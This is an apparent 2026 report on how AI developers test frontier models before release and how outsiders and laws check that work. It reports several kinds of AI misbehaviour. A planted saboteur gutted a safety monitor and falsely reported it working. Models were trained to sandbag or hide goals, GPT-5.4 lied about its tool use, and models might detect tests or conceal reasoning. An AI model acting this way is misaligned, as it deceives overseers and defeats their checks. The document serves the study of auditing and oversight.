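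In the hypothetical schedule, the developer could do everything through the fix on an earlier version. Once the final version was ready, only the repeat tests, the second round of reading and the decision would remain, which would take 3.5 days with the faster computers. No other change to the schedule saves as much time. Testing an earlier version also leaves time to fix unexpected problems, since one that takes three weeks to fix needn't delay the release if testers find it two months ahead.

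Starting early doesn't always leave time for repairs. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. That was early enough to influence the release decision, but six days would have been too few to repair a serious problem and check the result. In the schedule, the steps from the fix to the decision take 7.5 working days even with the faster computers.

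Results from an early version may not apply to the final one. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training in response to incidents with earlier versions, so someone who had tested only those versions would have been too pessimistic about the final model. Later training can also make a model more capable or better at hiding what it does, in which case early results would be too optimistic, which is more dangerous. The developer therefore still has to test the final version, and outside testers may have to divide a short period between versions. SecureBio, for example, covered two versions of GPT-5.5 in its eight days.

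Testing during training also exposes people to a model that nobody understands yet, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Chan agrees that earlier testing and tighter isolation help, but he told Axios that neither solves the underlying problem, because it's hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

### Staged release, and whether public release still matters most

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a small group, then to more people, and watches for problems at each stage. Mythos Preview went from the testing group to Anthropic's staff and then, on April 7, to a limited set of partners. By the time Anthropic published its safety findings, employees had been using versions of the model for six weeks.

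This supports the view of Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, that public release is no longer the important barrier. He wrote, "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." If that is the main danger, tests that finish just before public release come too late, and outside testers should get access during training.

Hobbhahn is right about harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Misuse is different, because a company's employees are fewer and better vetted than the public, which includes people who want to build weapons. (The separation between the two groups can fail, though, as when Anthropic's outside contractors had access without the bioweapon filters.) It therefore makes sense to have one check before internal use and another before public release. Anthropic seems to be moving in this direction. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces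 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that delaying only the public release widens the gap between the models a company uses and those everyone else can see. If a misaligned model helps to build its successor inside the company, it may pass on its goals, and by the time the successor is ready for release it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, society has less warning and fewer outsiders can study the best models. The essay's example is Mythos, which the public still didn't have four months after staff first got it.

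The essay concedes that a delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, and that public release speeds up rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. Its author thinks the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, but is far from confident. For a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, giving defenders access a few months early seems easier to justify than the essay allows.

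Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would reverse the usual order by letting a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its monitors to catch a user who is making a bioweapon, it shouldn't trust them to catch a model that is secretly sabotaging the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

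This is a good argument about monitors but a weaker one about filters that block dangerous requests. A model with unfinished filters may be too dangerous for the public but safe enough for a few hundred engineers whose work the company can watch. Patel's rule would stop those engineers from using it to develop the next model until the filters were ready and another 90 days had passed. Patel would probably accept that delay, because the rule would also give companies a strong reason to finish their safeguards. Without the rule, Patel expects companies to put less and less effort into public releases as internal research becomes more valuable.

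Ninety days of public use would provide the variety that Anthropic's 24-hour test lacked, because millions of people would try things that no tester had thought of. But it would reveal much less about how the model behaves with access to the company's own code and training systems, because customers don't have that access and the public version might have safeguards that the internal one lacks. The developer would still have to run its own tests for sabotage in those systems.

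## How can a developer test whether its review is good enough?

The most direct test is to plant known failures and count how many the developer's reviewers catch. A developer can also compare what separate teams find, track how often new kinds of failure turn up, and check its forecasts against what the model does after release. All four tests tend to make a review look better than it is, mostly because the failures they count are easier to find than the ones that matter most.

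### Planted failures

A developer can test its transcript reviewers by writing 20 transcripts that contain failures, mixing them into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they catch. It should also include some transcripts that look suspicious but have nothing wrong in them, because a reviewer who flags everything would catch all 20.

If the readers catch 18 out of 20, their catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Catching 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 82% and 95%.

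For some purposes, 20 planted failures are enough. If readers found no failures in 30,000 random transcripts, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 9,000 with a catch rate of 90%, and about 1 in 6,800 with a catch rate of 68%. The bigger problem is that the catch rate applies only to failures like the planted ones. Readers who catch 18 of 20 false claims about finished work might still miss every payment a model split to avoid an approval rule.

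In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Anthropic's researchers proposed such games in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then gave the model to human teams to audit. A person can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to run many games.

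In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and software combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them. A different agent, built to search broadly for bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

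The game most relevant to pre-deployment evaluation, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), tested Anthropic's own audit. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was working again. The usual automated behavioral audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each model is classified by coin toss.

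The software alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its average scores and overall summary obscured this evidence because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the software had rated as bizarre.

This is good evidence that somebody should read the worst transcripts instead of relying on averages, but weaker evidence that the software needs a person in general. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the software would have succeeded alone if the harmless versions had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. Catching three out of three is also compatible with a true catch rate as low as 29%.

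The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide. The results were much worse in a game run by UK AISI and others, in which one team built models to fool a team of auditors (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The first team, of three or four people, trained two models to sandbag, which means performing worse on a test than they could. It also trained three harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

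The auditors, another team of three or four, spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and mistook all three harmless models for sandbaggers. After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Their best method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

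The false accusations matter as much as the miss. Kaur gives the arithmetic for a clean verdict. Suppose an audit flags 90% of flawed models. If it also flags 10% of sound models, a clean verdict cuts the odds that a model is flawed to one-ninth of what they were. If it flags 85% of sound models, a clean verdict cuts the odds only to two-thirds, because the audit rarely clears even sound models. A developer that reports only how many planted flaws its reviewers caught leaves out the rate of false accusations, which this calculation also requires.

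Five models are too few to estimate either rate, but automated auditors make larger tests practical. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times, making ten guesses each time, and an investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. Investigations succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

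That tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It gave little advantage over ordinary chat on models that learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the strongest training against confessing. So the catch rate depends heavily on the method used to plant the flaw, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way flaws arise in ordinary training.

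Developers can get more realistic test cases from real incidents. Anthropic used the 2026 break-ins to test its monitoring software. But a developer can reuse only failures that somebody has already found.

### Overlap between independent teams

Two teams that search separately can give a rough idea of how many failures neither has found. Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 15, six of which the first team also found. The second team therefore found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the failures too, its 15 finds are 30% of the total, so the total is 50:

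estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Between them, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, so about 21 remain unseen.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a program, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. That paper uses Chapman's version of the formula, which is better for small numbers:

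estimated total = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47

With only six shared finds, either version of the estimate is very rough. A 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from the 29 failures already found to about 67, so anywhere from zero to about 38 failures could remain unfound.

The interval also assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, both teams will find the easy ones, the overlap will be large, and the estimate will be too low. For example, suppose there are really 175 failures, of which ten are easy and 165 are hard:

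| | Easy failures (10) | Hard failures (165) | Total (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by team A | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Found by team B | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Found by both, on average | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |

The teams' results are the same as before, so the formula again gives 50. But the teams have missed 146 failures instead of 21, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

Differences this large are plausible. The software security company Snyk (2026) had Claude review the same code five times with the same instructions. Claude reported 161 possible bugs that weren't on Snyk's own list. Of these, 80 turned up in only one run and 22 in all five. If all 161 had been equally easy to find, no more than about six would have turned up in every run. Some of the 161 may not be real bugs, but the same is true of a safety team's list of suspected failures until somebody checks it.

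The formula can also be applied to Anthropic's comparison of human attackers with Anvil. People used 48 types of strategy and Anvil used 36, with 30 types in common. The formula gives a total of about 58 types, only four more than the 54 that Anthropic saw. This estimate is probably too low, since obvious strategies would show up in both sets of records.

Two teams can also share a blind spot. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while crashing and restarting parts of the logging system. Theodoro then estimated how many actions the agents had taken, including those that no log had recorded, and could check the estimate against a separate, complete ledger.

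One estimate compared the logs with the final state of the agents' computer environment, where about 60% of the actions had left a trace. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 90%. When Theodoro used only the two kinds of log, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The crashes had interrupted both logs at the same time, so an action missing from one was often missing from the other.

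If two teams read only transcripts flagged by the same software, neither can find what the software missed. They may agree almost perfectly, and the formula will then give a very low estimate of how much is left to find. It would be better for one team to read flagged transcripts while the other attacks the model directly or reads transcripts at random. Dividing the topics between the teams, though, would artificially reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

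Somebody also has to decide when two findings are the same failure, and the estimate is sensitive to that decision. Accepting only four of the six matches would raise the estimated total from 50 to 75, while counting eight would lower it to about 38. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of intervals that contained the true number from 95% to 40%, and nothing in the estimates revealed the problem.

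Given these weaknesses, a developer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 21 unseen failures is a good reason to keep looking, and a developer shouldn't stop just because the estimate is zero.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve shows how many new kinds of failure reviewers find per hour. Suppose a team finds eight kinds in its first 20 hours, then three, one and none in the next three 20-hour periods. The team may have found nearly every kind of failure or run out of ideas.

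The curve is useful only if the team counts vulnerabilities carefully. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the discovery rate as the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, and measures novelty by comparing each finding with known attacks. Without such rules, a team could keep its curve rising by counting rewordings of one successful prompt as new vulnerabilities.

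Meta tracked a simpler rate for its Llama 2 models, the number of prompts per person per hour that got a forbidden answer. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model over several rounds of red teaming and retraining. Meta took the rate as a measure of the model's robustness, and retraining probably did help. But the rate would have fallen similarly if testers were running low on ideas.

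A team can also estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new. *STADS* (2018), a study of software testing, treats kinds of bug like species and uses a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next test finds a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If many kinds of failure have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Suppose 1,000 test runs reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of which appeared only once. The chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, so the team should expect to read around 200 more transcripts to find one. At five minutes each, that would take about 17 hours.

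This makes a reasonable stopping rule if the developer sets it before testing begins. For instance, it could continue until finding the next new kind of failure would take more than 100 hours of reading. At five minutes per transcript, that means each transcript has a chance of about 1 in 1,200 of showing a new kind. The estimate is rough when it depends on only five kinds, and the true chance could easily be twice as high. It also doesn't show how serious the next kind would be, so a developer worried about catastrophic failures should set a much stricter limit or not use this rule for them.

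The formula assumes that later tests resemble earlier ones. A flat curve can mislead for the same reason, because it describes only what the same testers will find if they continue in the same way. For example, when Anvil attacked the classifiers that people had tested in Anthropic's bug bounties, it found more severe jailbreaks. The earlier results had reflected the limits of the human testers' methods more than the strength of the classifiers.

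Software can also stop finding flaws while many remain. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how many known security flaws language models could find in a program. Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly old model, found 94% of the flaws in C programs that each contained one, but only 46% in C programs that each contained nine. In most programming languages, the models typically found three or four flaws in a program with nine. A plot of these finds would level off with more than half of the flaws still undiscovered.

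A developer can plant failures at different points in the review to help tell whether reviewers are finding fewer new failures because they are tired or because the model is safe. If they catch 90% of the planted failures in the first week and 50% in the third, part of the decline in new finds is due to the reviewers. The developer can also bring in a new team or a different tool once the reviewers stop finding new kinds of failure. If the new team or tool quickly finds five more kinds, the first team had run out of ideas. If it finds nothing new either, that is better evidence of safety than another 20 hours of review by the first team would be.

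### Comparison with later use

Real use is the most convincing test of a safety review, but the results come only after release. To learn the most from them, a developer can write down before release how often it expects each kind of failure, then measure the real rates in the same way.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for making such forecasts. OpenAI takes people's conversations with an earlier model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the real rate. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

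Using real conversations also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For ordinary safety and ability tests, the figure was about 99% or higher.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the forecast rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, from the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

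| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was very accurate, and OpenAI would have known from it that lying about tools was about to triple. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Based on the forecast, this behavior seemed to have almost disappeared, but it became three times as common.

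OpenAI also reports that the method correctly predicted whether a failure rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Each case was a kind of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven of the 13 right. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes in only four of the 13 cases and worked out the rest afterward.

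A developer can't select cases this way in advance, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the method was right in 20 (74%). Its accuracy when it predicted a large change is probably a more useful measure. Based on the paper's published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

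The simulation also has to beat a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that if they had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because OpenAI can fix its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

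Simulation can miss very rare harms because it covers only a sample of conversations. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but a product that handled a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

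It also works poorly for new harms, because the conversations come from people using an older model. People rarely ask a model to do something they know it can't do, so old conversations contain few of the requests people will make of a more capable model. Those new uses were a large part of the risk from Claude Mythos Preview. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, where a model can do more damage than in an ordinary chat.

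OpenAI tried the method separately on about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with the coding agent. Letting an untested model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the results of its actions. At first the simulations were unconvincing. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past results. The simulated sessions can therefore look realistic, but they still start from tasks that employees gave to an older model.

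The simulation can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for, but the evidence so far is a single case. Calculator hacking, which was fairly common, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later established that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release.

A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when both are wrong, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses about 80% of a certain kind of lie both in the simulation and after release, the two rates will agree, but both will be about five times too low. To catch this, people need to label a random sample of real conversations after release without seeing the grader's labels.

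## Who checks the developer's judgement, and what do rules require?

Outside reviewers check some of a developer's judgements, mostly on terms the developer sets. Laws and codes generally require companies to describe their safety review but seldom specify how much review they must do. The best-documented outside checks come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has been reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk since 2025.

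### What an outsider can find

Anthropic's employees know its models better than any outside reviewer does, and an internal team already reviews its risk reports. But outside reviewers can more easily ask questions whose answers might embarrass the company, and they can put the same questions to several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators had access to internal models and the models' raw reasoning at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

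METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it and sample data from the alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its visible reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out.

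Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR, an outside organization, asked for details about the basis for that answer, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This can happen without anyone being dishonest.

METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who hadn't seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is weak evidence. If one in five employees would have contradicted the company, one interview would have had an 80% chance of missing them, and ten would have had an 11% chance.

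METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It still listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. One of the significant issues was that Opus 4 might recognise a test without visibly reasoning about it, which would make good behaviour in the alignment tests less reassuring. METR wasn't very worried, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, but that reason gets weaker with every new model.

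In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. However, it considered several of the supporting claims weak and based its conclusion partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use.

### A survey that could not support its conclusion

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had scored at or near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

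METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what was wrong with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so 16 people who all thought the chance was 1% would have given the same result as 16 who all thought it was 45%. The survey's title also named the safety threshold the survey would help rule out, and the table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

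Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant, which could correct answers that were mistakenly alarming but not answers that were mistakenly reassuring. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

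The missing answer only slightly changes the result, from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 15, but the sample is tiny either way. If the 15 were a random sample of staff, up to 18% of all staff could have thought the model met the threshold. METR treated the sample size as a minor issue and worried more about the coarse answers and whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all.

The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, research could speed up enormously even with people still choosing its direction.

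METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. This is a problem for pre-deployment evaluation, because a developer doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it decides on a release. Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but its evidence wouldn't have been good enough for a more dangerous model.

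### What changed after the February report

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, so it dropped that issue from an updated version of its review. A new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in July. Its threshold for AI-driven acceleration applies whether the company observes a doubling in the pace of progress or only expects one (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). This covers the case that METR said the February argument had missed, although METR's review may not have prompted the change.

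The biggest change was in METR's access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, starting on August 12. At 40 hours a week each, that is roughly 1,100 hours. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

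This access let METR compare the public version of the August Risk Report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

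The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two and the company suspected the true figure was lower. But readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The problem lay in how the company summarised an estimate it already had, so reading more transcripts wouldn't have revealed it.

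| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist, written answers, calls with staff and one structured interview | Could check for confidential information; changed nothing | Risk is low; some evidence overstated |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Public report, a private supplement and written answers | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk is very low; the report doesn't establish it |
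| November 2026, automated research by the models of July 15 | Private report, internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information; did so heavily in the accompanying assessment | Risk was low; early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### Publication rights, money and personal ties

Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but the public could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

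METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but thinks Congress should ask to see the full version. A second evaluator with the same access could also help by saying whether it agreed with METR, without revealing anything confidential.

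A veto is worse for readers than redaction, because they may never learn what a blocked review found. Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of the February report and over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a shorter METR review of another part of the August report. It used neither veto. While METR was reviewing the February report, Anthropic also let it say publicly that the work was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

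The terms improved in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

Funding is a harder problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 11 weeks of work, though it got free use of the models. Accenture, a large consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside the company, is paid. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay their financial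 auditors, but those auditors follow established standards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too powerless to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

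METR's record answers part of this criticism. METR has said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate and that the company had plausibly passed a threshold without declaring it. But METR agreed that the risk was low in all four reviews whose conclusions appear above. It was probably right each time, but nobody has yet seen what METR would do, or how Anthropic would respond, if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Gyges is clearly right about authority, because Anthropic grants the access and decides whether to release the model.

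Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, may also request an outside review of a risk report. It didn't request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would at least not owe the job to the managers whose decisions it was reviewing.

### Claude's 24-minute review

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the misalignment section of the August Risk Report and included the result in the report. The review took 24 minutes. The section is more than 60 pages long with its appendix, so a person would need a couple of hours just to read it.

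Criticism from a reviewer like this takes little effort to get and can be useful, because people can check a specific objection no matter who raised it. Approval is much less useful. One of the claims under review was that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to exist unnoticed in Anthropic's models. If that claim were false, the reviewer might itself be misaligned and have a motive to approve the report. Anthropic can't use approval to tell which kind of model it has if a misaligned model would give it as readily as a sound one.

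This review differs from METR's better ones mainly in how the reviewers got their information, not in how fast they worked. METR found the missing survey answer through correspondence, the training pressure through a follow-up question and the figure of 1.97 in a private document. Nobody could have found these by reading the public reports. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Software may already be a reasonable substitute for some of the human work in that kind of reading.

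AI models can also review more effectively when they have more records to read. With access to internal discussions, Claude Mythos 5 found real omissions in a draft of the Mythos 5.1 system card. But Anthropic still chose the records, and a model can't easily tell when a relevant one is missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that METR's request for transcripts of the hacking tests led Anthropic to a set that its own search had missed.

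A developer could measure how much of the review software can do by planting errors in a copy of a risk report. It might change ten details, such as a survey count or the conditions of a test, and give the copy to Claude, another company's model and human reviewers. Some errors should be detectable from the text alone, and others only by checking the underlying data or talking to staff. Claude might well find more of the first kind than people. Finding the second kind depends mostly on whether the reviewer can demand the data and get answers from staff.

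### What the rules require

The most detailed rules on human effort are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

Under the code, an evaluation team must combine technical expertise in AI with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. Suggested qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, or three years of work in a relevant field. Companies must also give the team adequate model access, computing power, staff and time.

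The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This includes time to design, debug and run the tests and analyse the results. It is not a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it. It also doesn't fix the amount of work, since 20 eight-hour days come to 160 hours for one person and 1,600 for a team of ten.

Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own. They can skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the second could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

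The code sets one small minimum for transcripts. A company's confidential report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials see what a test looked like and spot a badly broken one. Five samples are too few to establish a failure rate, because even if all five are clean, they rule out only rates above about 45%.

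California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that exaggerated its review could face a penalty.

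New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but it doesn't require a specific amount of human review either.

US federal arrangements are harder to assess. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The framework may contain strict requirements for human review, but outsiders can't read them and so can't tell whether a developer has met them.

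| Rule | Amount of review it specifies | What companies must explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 20 business days, as an example; five random samples per evaluation | How they tested, who tested, and why the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | None | Their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Much the same as in California, from 2027 |
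| White House accord and framework | None that is public | Unclear |

A fixed amount of human review would be easier to enforce, but a rule that people must read 1,000 transcripts, for example, would be excessive for a minor update and almost useless for checking a claim about failures that occur once in a million runs. Requiring developers to explain how much review they chose would suit both cases, provided that someone who understands the explanation can reject it. California's law doesn't provide for anyone to do so before release.

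### Standards for reporting and assurance

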